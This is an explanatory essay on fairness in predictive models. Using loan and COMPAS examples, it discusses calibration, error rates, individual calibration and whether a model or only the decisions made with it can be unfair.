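# Can a Predictive Model Be Unfair Without Protected Attributes? Calibration, Individual Fairness and Accuracy

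## What would it mean for a predictive model to be unfair?

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for an outcome not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether the police will arrest a defendant again. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare among the fields where such scores now inform decisions. The study of whether those decisions are fair is called fairness in machine learning. The field is young, although psychologists have asked similar questions about educational tests since the 1960s. Most of this work compares groups, such as women with men or Black defendants with white defendants. That leaves open whether a model can be unfair by itself, whether unfairness can arise where no such groups are involved,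 and whether accurate prediction competes with fairness or is part of it.

### From a record to a decision

Marta applies to a bank for a loan of 20,000 euros. The bank records her income, her debts, her years in her present job and the number of payments she has missed. These facts are called features. The bank wants to predict whether she will default, so its analysts have fitted a model to the records of past borrowers. About one in five past borrowers with features like Marta's defaulted, so her score is 0.2. If X stands for the features and Y = 1 for default, the score is an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of default given her features x.

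Whether Marta gets a loan depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose, as well as on her score. Suppose the bank earns 3,000 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 6,000 on one that ends in default. Lending to a person with score s then earns an average of 3,000(1 − s) − 6,000s euros. This is positive when s is below one third, so the bank lends to everyone who scores below that threshold. Marta's score is 0.2, which gives an expected profit of 2,400 − 1,200 = 1,200 euros, and she gets the loan. If falling collateral prices raised the loss on a default to 15,000 euros, the threshold would drop to one sixth and the bank would refuse her, though neither her record nor her score had changed.

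Marta's treatment is what the bank does to her on the basis of her score. The treatment rule is the function that maps the quantity treatment is meant to depend on (here the probability of default) to the treatment a person should get. The model estimates that quantity but doesn't supply the rule, which in this case comes from the bank's profits and losses.

Other choices come earlier and are easier to overlook. Someone chose which features to record, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that one person can score above another with one set of features and below with a different set. The bank has repayment data only for people it lent to, who may not resemble its current applicants. Someone also limited the options to lending or refusing, when a longer loan at a lower rate might have suited many of those refused. A complaint that "the model is unfair" can really be about any of these steps.

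### Measuring a model on 100 people

Suppose the bank, as an experiment, lends to 100 applicants regardless of their scores and waits to see who defaults. Half of the applicants live east of a river and half live west of it. The model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.6. With the threshold at one third, the bank would ordinarily have refused everyone who scored 0.6, and we will call these applicants "flagged".

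| District | Score | People | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.2 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| East | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| West | 0.2 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| West | 0.6 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome: 36% for all applicants, 26% in the east and 46% in the west. Accuracy, in its simplest sense, is the share of people whom the threshold sorts correctly. Here 24 flagged people defaulted and 48 unflagged people repaid, which makes 72%. (More loosely, "accuracy" and "predictive performance" also cover how close the scores themselves come to the outcomes.)

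The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged. Of the 64 borrowers who repaid, 16 were flagged because they had a score of 0.6, so the rate is 25%. These borrowers would have gone without a loan. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not flagged. Of the 36 borrowers who did not repay, 12 were not flagged, so the rate is 33%.

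Calibration starts from the score instead of the outcome. A model is calibrated if, among people given score r, a share r have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every score r.

The bank's model passes. Of the 60 people with a score of 0.2, 12 defaulted, and of the 40 with a score of 0.6, 24 did. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) treats this property as a measure of predictive performance and not as a fairness concept. Calibration within groups is the version that enters debates about fairness. It demands the same match inside each named group a:

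P(Y = 1 | S = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a.

The model fails this test. Among applicants with a score of 0.2, 10% defaulted in the east and 30% in the west. Among those with a score of 0.6, 50% defaulted in the east and 70% in the west. The scores therefore overstate risk by ten percentage points for eastern applicants and understate it by the same amount for western applicants, and these errors cancel out when the two regions are combined.

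Changing the threshold changes the error rates but not the calibration. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.7, it would flag nobody, so the false positive rate would fall to zero and the false negative rate would rise to 100%, while every score in the table stayed the same.

### Two meanings of "without protected attributes"

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that must not count against a person under law or social norms. Discrimination law lists these characteristics for credit, housing and employment. Elsewhere, as Mitchell and colleagues note, an attribute may be sensitive because of local history and the task, even if no statute covers it.

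The phrase "without protected attributes" can mean that no attribute is treated as protected. Suppose Jonas applied on the same day as Marta and is exactly as likely to repay. A clerk entered another customer's missed payments in his file, so he scored 0.4 and the bank turned him down. His grievance has nothing to do with his sex, his origin or any other group he belongs to. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, allows that one can be unfair to a person by treating them worse for no reason at all. Individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, expresses this grievance in general terms without mentioning groups.

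Jonas complains that the bank treated him worse than Marta and that it treated him worse than he deserved. The second complaint would stand even if Marta had never applied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some scholars think fairness is inherently comparative and doubt that complaints like the second are about fairness at all.

The same phrase can also describe a setting in which some attribute is protected but the model does not receive it. For example, a lender might delete the column for sex from its data and fit the model to the rest. The idea that this makes the model fair is usually called "fairness through unawareness", and Höltgen and Oliver (2025) report in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that machine learning researchers have long criticised it as insufficient. One reason for doubt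 is that other columns may be proxies, which carry information about the removed attribute.

An answer for one setting does not necessarily apply to the other. Jonas's case gives no reason to think that deleting a column fails, and a lender whose proxies work against women does not show that anyone is wronged in a world where sex does not matter. Both settings fall under the question of whether a model can be unfair without protected attributes, and the best-known dispute in the field is about the second.

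### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that the American company Northpointe, later renamed equivant, sold to courts and prison services. It scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation whose headline called the software "biased against blacks". The reporters also wrote that the scores came from 137 questions and that "Race is not one of the questions." equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* adds that most of those questions concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

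Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said.

The reporters matched the scores to criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and put the medium and high bands together as "higher risk". The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* yield these figures:

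| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Sorted correctly, among all (accuracy) | 64% | 67% |

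ProPublica based its case on two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk, while among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low-risk.

Northpointe rejected the conclusion. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that the company cited an accuracy of about 60 percent for both groups and argued that a test that is right equally often for everyone cannot be biased. The word "accuracy" was used a little loosely in this exchange, since the figure of about 60 percent matches the share of higher-risk defendants whom the police arrested again, shown in the fifth row of the table. The share of all defendants whom the tool classified correctly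 is somewhat higher and is also close to equal for the two groups.

Criminologists defended the tool on different grounds. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that defendants with the same score were roughly equally likely to be rearrested, whatever their race. In the high band, 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants were rearrested; in the medium band, 53% and 56%; and in the low band, 29% and 35%. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) found the same for individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

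Equal COMPAS scores went with similar rates in both groups, though the match was closer at the top of the scale than at the bottom. People usually call this result calibration within groups, but strictly it is something weaker. A COMPAS score is a rank from 1 to 10, not a probability, so a 7 cannot match a rate of 60% the way a score of 0.6 can.

ProPublica's data also contained an error. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a mistake in handling screening dates had raised the two-year recidivism rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The correction changes the base rate and the share of flagged people who reoffend but has little effect on the error rates or overall accuracy, so it does not overturn ProPublica's main finding.

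Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. When they counted only the high band as a positive prediction, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants, and the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. This objection helps the tool less than they supposed, because the ratio between the two false positive rates grew. But since the error rates changed while every defendant's score stayed the same, ProPublica's results depended on the cutoff as well as the scores.

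Both sides calculated their figures correctly but disagreed about which ones bear on fairness. When base rates differ, as they did in Broward County, a score that means the same for both groups will generally produce unequal error rates. This follows from arithmetic and is not specific to COMPAS. Both sides implicitly agreed that the absence of a question about race did not settle the matter, since Northpointe also defended its product by comparing Black defendants with white ones.

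*Machine Bias* also makes a complaint that got less attention, which is that the tool ranked two people in the wrong order. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, and the police did not charge her again. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3, and he went on to commit a grand theft. The article presents the pair as evidence of racial bias, but the complaint about their ranking would be just as strong if both people were the same race. It is also hard to prove from what happened afterwards. About one in four high scorers were not rearrested. Even a perfectly calibrated score would lead us to expect some people like this, and any one person who stays out of trouble may be one of them.

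### Three claims

The argument of Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025) in *What is Fairness?* cuts across both sides of that dispute. It consists of three claims.

The first is that a model alone cannot be unfair. A score affects people only when somebody acts on it, so only that treatment can be unfair. On this view, the unfairness in the Florida case would lie in detaining defendants based on a score, and ProPublica's headline called the wrong thing unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, comes close to this view when he observes that calling a tool "unfair" is often shorthand for a judgment about the whole decision process. Hedden, however, applies the word to the algorithm itself, which he holds might be perfectly fair even if people put its predictions to nefarious uses. A model that can be fair regardless of its use can presumably be unfair regardless of it too.

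The second claim is that poor individual calibration can make treatment unfair even when no attribute is protected. Individual calibration means that each person's score equals that person's own probability of the outcome. Jonas's score did not equal his probability of default. He was as likely to default as Marta, but his score was twice hers, and the threshold lay between their scores. This argument largely depends on whether Jonas has his own probability of default, distinct from the default rates among people who resemble him on paper.

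Bothmann and colleagues draw the third claim from this, that predictive performance is necessary for fairness. If people are treated unfairly because their scores are wrong, a model that predicts badly cannot be the basis of fair treatment, even if its errors are spread evenly across groups. Good prediction is not sufficient, since an accurate forecast can still serve a policy that nobody ought to have. But the claim conflicts with the common picture in which a designer gives up some accuracy to gain some fairness. Brennan's remark about poverty and joblessness is a test case. If dropping those items makes the scores less accurate, then on this view it may also reduce fairness, and the people harmed may include some of those the omission was supposed to protect.

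## Can a model be unfair before anyone acts on it?

Whether a model alone can be unfair depends on what kinds of things can be fair or unfair. *What Is Fairness?*, by Bothmann and colleagues, starts from ordinary usage, in which fairness typically concerns how people treat each other. The paper sorts the parts of an automated decision process into actions against people, other actions, and artifacts, and applies the word "fair" only to actions against people. Refusing someone a loan is such an action, whereas a fitted model is an artifact. A model can still lead to an unfair action, because the decision-maker relies on it to estimate the characteristic that matters for the decision, such as how likely someone is to repay.

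This claim is narrower than it may sound. Bothmann and colleagues do not deny that a predictive model can do damage, only that the model itself can be unfair. Similarly, if a faulty thermometer leads a nurse to send a feverish child home, the parents have a complaint against the clinic and perhaps the manufacturer, but they would hardly call the thermometer unfair.

### One model and two lending policies

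Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) reach the same conclusion in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* by looking at how decisions work. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction has no direct impact and different decision-makers can use the same prediction differently.

Their example is a bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, which is one minus the probability of default used for Marta. Let α be the bank's profit if the applicant repays, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what it would earn by putting the money to another use. Lending brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average and refusing brings in γ, so the bank does better by lending when

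pα − (1 − p)β > γ.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(α + β) > β + γ, and therefore

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Marta's bank had α = 3,000, β = 6,000 and γ = 0, so its threshold was a two-thirds chance of repayment, or a one-third chance of default, as before.

Suppose a bank loses 50,000 euros on a default and could earn 1,000 elsewhere. If it makes 10,000 on a loan that is repaid, its threshold is 51/60, or 0.85. If it raises its interest rate and makes 20,000, the threshold falls to 51/70, or about 0.73, assuming the higher rate doesn't itself cause more defaults. An applicant who scores 0.8 would therefore get a loan only at the higher rate.

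The change can also reverse which group fares worse. Suppose the model is calibrated in both the eastern and western districts, and 77 of the 100 applicants in each district would repay.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.9 | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants scoring 0.8 | 10 | 55 |
| Applicants scoring 0.6 | 40 | 25 |
| Would repay | 77 | 77 |
| Good borrowers refused at threshold 0.85 | 32 (42%) | 59 (77%) |
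| Good borrowers refused at threshold 0.73 | 24 (31%) | 15 (19%) |

At the lower interest rate, the bank turns away far more good borrowers in the west than in the east, and at the higher rate it turns away more in the east. Nobody can tell from the model alone which district has reason to complain. A bank could also set a separate threshold for each district, and Scantamburlo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the same model can be used in a fair or an unfair system.

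The example shows that error rates are properties of the whole system, but not that every property relevant to fairness is. Calibration stays the same whatever the bank charges, and Scantamburlo and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is more a property of the model than of its use. Separate thresholds also cannot fix every fault. If the model gave all western applicants the same score of 0.77 but made fine distinctions among eastern applicants, the bank could equalise the number of loans but still could not tell which westerners would repay.

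Hedden generalizes this point in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He argues that if fairness requires anything of scores, it does so whether or not anybody uses them. It would be odd for a score to become unfair only when a loan officer opened the file. Bothmann and colleagues can accept this and reply that fairness requires nothing of scores as such. On their view, good calibration is a means to fair treatment, as an accurate thermometer is a means to good care. Hedden's point is a stronger objection to the view that fairness requires a model to be calibrated, but only while the model is in use.

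The model and the decision are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Many models output only a label, such as "will repay", usually with a cutoff at 0.5. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that such a label is of little use to a bank. An applicant with p = 0.6 would be labeled "will repay", but even with a profit of 10,000 euros on a repaid loan, the bank would lose an average of 14,000 euros by lending to her. Whoever set the cutoff made part of the lending decision without knowing the interest rate. Similarly, a vendor who prints "high risk" beside a defendant's name makes part of the decision about that defendant. The argument for "no" therefore works best for models that output probabilities.

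In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) shifts the focus still further from the model, arguing that we should judge the organisation and its procedures and that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be locking people up to prevent crimes they had not committed, and whether the state may do that would still be a serious question.

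His main example is automated hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders test whether the tools predict job performance. One tool, Retorio, gave a candidate's video a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity falls on people with low incomes, and comparing groups within one system cannot reveal that.

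Narayanan makes a good case that a model's statistics are not enough to judge a practice. But the bookshelf tool seems faulty in a way that bears on fairness even before an employer looks at its output, because it marks people down for something irrelevant to the work. The two sides disagree about whether to call that unfair or merely a defect.

### Lazar and Stone on predictive justice

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that some defects of this kind make the model itself unjust. In a handout for *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that moral norms apply directly to predictive models, alongside the norms of good evidence and separately from the norms for decisions. They consider a model predictively just only if any improvement for systematically disadvantaged groups would make it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones.

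Suppose a face-recognition model correctly identifies 95% of people in an advantaged group and 80% in a disadvantaged one. If training it on more varied photographs would raise the 80% to 90% and lower the advantaged group's accuracy by one percentage point, the current model fails the test. If the only way to gain one point for the disadvantaged group were to lower the advantaged group's accuracy by twenty, the model would pass. Between these cases, deciding what counts as "disproportionate" takes judgement. Because the principle uses "only if", a model that passes may still be unjust for some other reason.

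Lazar and Stone base the principle on the empirical claim that societies' tools for representing the world, from sensors to the census, work better for better-off people because their makers treat advantaged people's experience as normal. Background injustice helps cause the poorer performance for disadvantaged people, which in turn helps sustain the injustice. A modeller therefore has two reasons to improve that performance, which are to remedy past injustice and to avoid taking part in ongoing injustice. Neither reason depends on any particular decision made with the model.

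Lazar and Stone put most weight on whether the model's underperformance for a group is avoidable. If many of the group's members lie close to the threshold, even the best possible predictor will make more mistakes about them than about a group of clear cases. Lazar and Stone explain Hedden's example of predicting coin flips this way and find no predictive injustice in it. They contrast it with exam-invigilation software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. In their view, an injustice is more serious when its cause is more objectionable. They also think a state or a large technology company does worse by endorsing an unjust model than an individual or a small contractor does.

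They keep all this apart from the justice of decisions partly because people want to justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, and that justification is circular if people have already judged the prediction by the decision it leads to. They also fear that engineers who aim at just outcomes will skew predictions towards their own politics and bypass democratic procedures. They would therefore test a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and let those with the authority to decide choose a threshold within that range.

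The bank's two policies show that the principle depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.73 are both sensible for a lender, yet western borrowers suffer more wrongful refusals at one and eastern borrowers at the other. A verdict that holds across the range would have to rest on something that varies less with the threshold than error rates do, such as how well the scores separate people who repay from people who do not. A modeller must also know roughly what the model is for to judge which thresholds are reasonable, so the principle makes the assessment independent of any single decision but not of decisions altogether.

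*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different doubt by comparing two policing algorithms. Both track crime patterns, harm demographic groups unevenly and operate under structural injustice, yet they seem morally different. According to the paper, current theories of fairness, including predictive justice, cannot fully explain that difference. This would limit how much Lazar and Stone's principle explains, but it would not refute them, since they agree that just outcomes and procedures matter more than predictive justice.

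A more basic limit is that the principle protects only systematically disadvantaged groups, so it does not cover Jonas, whose file contained another customer's missed payments. If his score wronged him before the bank refused him, it must be because a false judgement can wrong the person it is about.

### Can a judgement wrong someone?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought a judgement could be unfair even if no one acted on it. In *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), he distinguished being treated worse than others from being treated worse than one deserves, and placed unfair derogatory judgements in the second category. Jonas's two complaints differ in the same way. Thinking an honest man dishonest does him an injustice, even if one has no opinion about anyone else.

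On this view, a score of 0.4 rates Jonas as a worse risk than he is. If the score is a judgement about Jonas, it is false and he has a complaint of Feinberg's kind. But the score may only record how often past borrowers with such a file defaulted. In that case it can be true, and the falsehood is in what the clerk entered.

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. In her main example, a waiter named Spencer believes that a Black diner in his section will tip badly, and he cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. Philosophers call a wrong that consists in what one believes about a person a doxastic wrong. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* likewise holds that such wrongs do not depend on whether the belief is false or unflattering.

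Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if it never affects how they are treated. She is responding to the objection that Spencer does no wrong until he gives the diner worse service. In her example, a security guard believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the handbag she is carrying, but he dislikes his employer too much to stop her. He behaves exactly as he would if he thought the bag was hers, yet Basu thinks he has wronged her. She points out that people can be wronged without being harmed or knowing about it, as when a partner's infidelity never comes to light. Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which both Hedden and Scantamburlo and colleagues mention, concerns a related wrong, refusing out of prejudice to believe what someone says.

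If Basu is right, a calibrated score that draws on group averages could be unfair even if it is accurate, because it resembles Spencer's belief about the diner. Lazar's abstract for a seminar at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI relates predictive justice to doxastic wrong.

In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) defend the view that a belief can wrong someone, but they also explain why this is puzzling. Moral considerations do not bear on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding or dropping it. They also seem redundant once the evidence has been weighed. The same puzzle arises for scores. If Jonas's score is incorrect, it seems enough to call it inaccurate, and if it is correct, it is unclear what he could ask the bank to change.

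In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre reject the idea that beliefs can wrong people. One of their arguments uses degrees of confidence, which are much like a model's scores. You have stopped drinking, but a colleague spills wine on your sleeve and your partner smells it when you come home. Your partner's confidence that you are drinking again rises from 10% to 80%, short of outright belief. This would offend you in much the same way as an outright belief would, so if beliefs can wrong people, degrees of confidence should be able to as well. But the smell of wine is evidence, and asking your partner to stay at 10% means asking them to ignore it.

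Enoch and Spectre conclude that any wrong lies in something close to the belief, perhaps your partner's failure to ask you first, rather than in the belief itself. They don't object to calling a belief wrongful if it inherits the fault from careless gathering of evidence. This suits Jonas. He could demand that somebody check the file, though he could hardly demand that the bank's analysts write down 0.2 when all their evidence supports 0.4.

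Their account seems to fit scores better than Basu's does. In the handbag case, Jada is hurt because the guard thinks ill of her, but a number in a database is nobody's opinion until a person accepts it. If doxastic wrongs exist, then, the loan officer would commit one by taking the score as the truth about Jonas, after the model has produced it but before the loan is refused. Yet one difference between models and beliefs supports Lazar and Stone. People cannot usually choose their beliefs, but analysts do choose their training data and which errors to work on first. The evidence alone does not settle whose errors those should be, so a moral reason is not redundant in that choice.

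### Publishing a score, and scores that come true

Predictions are rarely kept private, and sharing one can affect a person before anyone else acts on it. If a university tells an applicant that she has a 20% chance of graduating, she may give up the idea of studying, even if the university would gladly admit her. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave aside cases in which people receive predictions and decide for themselves. Harm can also occur without a decision about anyone in particular. Hedden says that even a fair algorithm might strengthen harmful stereotypes by drawing attention to statistics about a group.

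Those who answer no can accommodate these cases, because publishing a score is an action, and the publisher may have acted unfairly. Scantamburlo and colleagues treat unjust beliefs the same way, as equivalent to a decision rule in the decision-maker's mind. But counting so much as action weakens the claim that a model can't be unfair before anyone acts on it. If publishing a score and even believing it are actions, the claim covers little beyond scores that no one has ever taken seriously.

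The question is harder when a score changes the outcome it predicts. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) invent a defendant called Tyler, who is 18 and has no criminal record when police arrest him with drugs. A risk tool rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison he joins a gang for protection from a cellmate who is blackmailing him. Within six months of his release he shoots a man dead in a robbery, so the prediction comes true because the court acted on it.

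For this to happen in practice, scores must affect sentences and prison must make people more likely to reoffend. The studies that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen review find that the effect of scores on sentences varies widely between judges. Judges report using risk scores, more often to lighten the sentences of low-risk defendants than to toughen those of high-risk ones. In the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, the court listed the risk tools among its reasons for ruling out probation. It later maintained that it would have passed the same sentence without considering the scores, but Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that this doesn't settle what it would have done with different scores. They also cite studies that compare similar defendants with and without time in custody and find more reoffending after custody, in some cases even after short pretrial detention.

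This is hard to detect. Suppose each of 100 defendants has a 30% chance of reoffending on probation and a 60% chance after prison, and the judge imprisons anyone with a score above 0.5. If a model scores them all at 0.6, the judge imprisons them all, and about 60 reoffend. If a model scores them all at 0.3, they all get probation, and about 30 reoffend. Both models are calibrated, so the first would also pass a check against the records, even though its use led to about 30 more people reoffending.

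Bothmann and colleagues could still attribute the unfairness to the judge's sentence, since the harm comes through that decision. But the example undermines the idea that one can evaluate the prediction before considering the decision. The figure of 0.6 is neither right nor wrong about a defendant until someone specifies what the court will do with him. Scantamburlo and colleagues' general formula allows for this because the probability of the outcome can depend on the decision. A modeller who accounted for that dependence would give the judge two numbers, 0.3 for probation and 0.6 for prison, and the judge would then have less reason to choose prison.

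### What the modeller owes

Much of the dispute is about words. Both sides agree that people who act on bad scores can treat others unfairly and that the makers of the scores may share the blame. Scantamburlo and colleagues place the final responsibility for fair decisions on the decision-maker, but they also require the modeller to provide the model, a statement of its performance, and a way to turn its scores into probabilities. If the decision-maker wants to satisfy a condition of fairness between groups, the modeller must also report each group's calibration and distribution of scores, and needs the decision-maker to say which groups matter. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen would add information about how using the model may change the outcomes, and would hold developers and users accountable for harm that results from neglecting it.

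The two answers differ in some cases. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.85, and an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.6 scores 0.3. The bank would have refused her even with the correct score. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that errors far from the threshold make no difference as long as the decision rule stays fixed, so on their view nobody has treated her unfairly. On Feinberg's view, the low judgement could still be an injustice to her. "No" is easier to accept here, since it is hard to say what the bank owes her for an error that did not affect its decision, although she has good reason to want the score corrected before another lender sees it.

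Other cases favour Lazar and Stone. Suppose a vendor builds invigilation software, finds that it wrongly flags darker-skinned students more often, and says so in its documentation. A college reads the warning and never uses the software, so no student is harmed. Lazar and Stone would still fault the software if a modest effort could have fixed the problem. Someone who thinks models cannot be unfair may answer that the fault lies in how the vendor built it, since building is a human act. But they would then be accepting that engineers have a duty they cannot meet just by warning the customer. They would disagree with Lazar and Stone only about whether to call the software itself unfair, or just the way the vendor built it.

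The answer makes little practical difference to Jonas, because the bank acted on his score. He still has to explain why the refusal was unfair when no protected attribute contributed to it.

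## How can treatment be unfair when no attribute is protected?

Jonas's best argument is that Marta got her loan even though she was no more likely to repay than he was. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues base a general account of fairness on this kind of reasoning.

### From Aristotle's rule to a treatment rule

The reasoning goes back to Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle traces quarrels over distribution to cases where equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He argues that shares should be proportional to merit. If A and B are the merits of two people and C and D are their shares, the distribution is just when A/B = C/D, a relation called geometric proportion. His example is a business partnership, which divides its common funds in the ratio of what the partners put in. If one partner contributed 3,000 and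 the other 1,000, and they have 800 to divide, the first gets 600 and the second gets 200.

Aristotle uses a different proportion, the arithmetical, for correcting wrongs. Suppose two men have 500 each and one cheats the other out of 100, leaving them with 600 and 400. The judge takes 100 from the cheat and gives it to the victim, so both are back at the midpoint of 500. It makes no difference whether a good man defrauded a bad man or the reverse. Merit matters when people distribute something, as a bank does with loans, but not when a court corrects a wrong.

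The rule about equals has no content until someone says in what respect people must be equal. Aristotle noticed this too. Everyone agreed that shares should follow merit, he wrote, but democrats meant free status by it, oligarchs meant wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy meant excellence. Bothmann and colleagues make the relevant respect depend on the task, so that two people can be equals for a loan and unequals for a place in an orchestra. A person's standing in that respect is their worthiness, or task-specific merit, written w. The treatment rule s then determines the treatment t:

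t = s(w).

Two people with the same w get the same t. The function must also be monotonic, meaning that t never gets worse as w rises, so a less worthy person is never treated better than a more worthy one.

The formula is looser than Aristotle's proportion, which requires t = kw for some constant k. A cutoff is monotonic but not proportional. A lender that requires a repayment probability of 0.80 treats an applicant at 0.81 like one at 0.99 and unlike one at 0.79. Someone who takes "unequals unequally" literally could object to treating the first two applicants alike. The answer must be that the norm determines which differences matter, and that for this lender, differences among probabilities above 0.80 do not.

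For a loan, Bothmann and colleagues set w equal to π(i), the probability that applicant i will repay. In this section, a high score is therefore good for the applicant. Whether a person has such a probability is a difficult question, but suppose for now that everyone does. Treatment is "descriptively unfair" if it departs from what the rule prescribes for the person's actual worthiness. The bank's refusal of Jonas was descriptively unfair because his probability of repaying was 0.8, above the bank's cutoff of two thirds.

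The verdict depends on accepting the rule and the measure of worthiness, so it doesn't settle whether banks should lend based on the chance of repayment. It also doesn't cover cases with a protected attribute, which Bothmann and colleagues handle using a fictitious world where the attribute has no causal effect.

### How a score comes to differ from π(i)

A lender works from a record x and a score r(x), without knowing π(i). Between the score and the person lies a third quantity, π(x), which is the average of π(i) over everyone with the record x. The total error in a person's score therefore has two parts:

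r(x) − π(i) = [r(x) − π(x)] + [π(x) − π(i)].

The first bracket is estimation error. Analysts have to infer π(x) from a limited number of past borrowers, often with a formula that fits the data imperfectly. The second bracket is coarsening error, which arises because the model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features, although they differ in other ways. This error would remain even if the lender had unlimited data on people with those features.

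Individual calibration is the requirement that the total error be zero for every person:

r(x) = π(i) for every person i, where x is that person's record.

Coarsening is enough to break individual calibration, though it leaves ordinary calibration intact.

### Renters and owners

Suppose 100 renters and 100 homeowners apply to the lender that requires a repayment probability of 0.80. Half of the renters have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6, so their average is 0.75. Half of the homeowners have 0.9 and half have 0.7, so their average is 0.80. The model uses only housing status and estimates both averages perfectly.

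| Applicants | π(i) | Score | Lender's decision | Decision prescribed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 renters | 0.9 | 0.75 | Refuse | Lend |
| 50 renters | 0.6 | 0.75 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 owners | 0.9 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |
| 50 owners | 0.7 | 0.80 | Lend | Refuse |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet the lender makes the wrong decision for half of the applicants. It refuses a renter at 0.9 but accepts an owner at 0.9, who is equally risky, and an owner at 0.7, who is a worse risk. Any monotonic rule that lends to someone at 0.7 must also lend to someone at 0.9, so the renter has a complaint whatever cutoff the lender should have used. This complaint doesn't depend on housing being a protected attribute or a proxy for one.

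Now suppose the lender doesn't know the renters' average and estimates it from 20 past renters, of whom 17 repaid. The estimate is 0.85, so the lender accepts every renter. The good renters now get their loans, but only because the sample was favourable by chance, and the renters at 0.6 get loans they shouldn't get under the rule. For a good renter, the estimation error of +0.10 partly cancels the coarsening error of −0.15, so her score is only 0.05 too low. For a renter at 0.6, both errors are positive, and the score is 0.25 too high. The lender still makes the wrong decision about 50 of the 100 renters, but they are now the renters at 0.6 instead of the good renters.

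Such a sample is common. If the lender drew 20 past renters at random, the estimate would be 0.80 or higher about 41% of the time. With 200 past renters, it would be that high about 6% of the time. More data would thus bring the estimate close to 0.75, and the lender would go back to refusing the good renters.

To help them, the lender needs more features, but adding features can make estimation harder. Ten yes-or-no features divide borrowers into 1,024 possible groups, so 20,000 past borrowers would leave about 20 in each group on average. Analysts usually reduce the problem by assuming that the features combine in a simple way, but this introduces other errors where the assumption is false. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a badly designed road junction. People who live near it may have more accidents, but an insurer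 can learn this only if it has data on enough of them.

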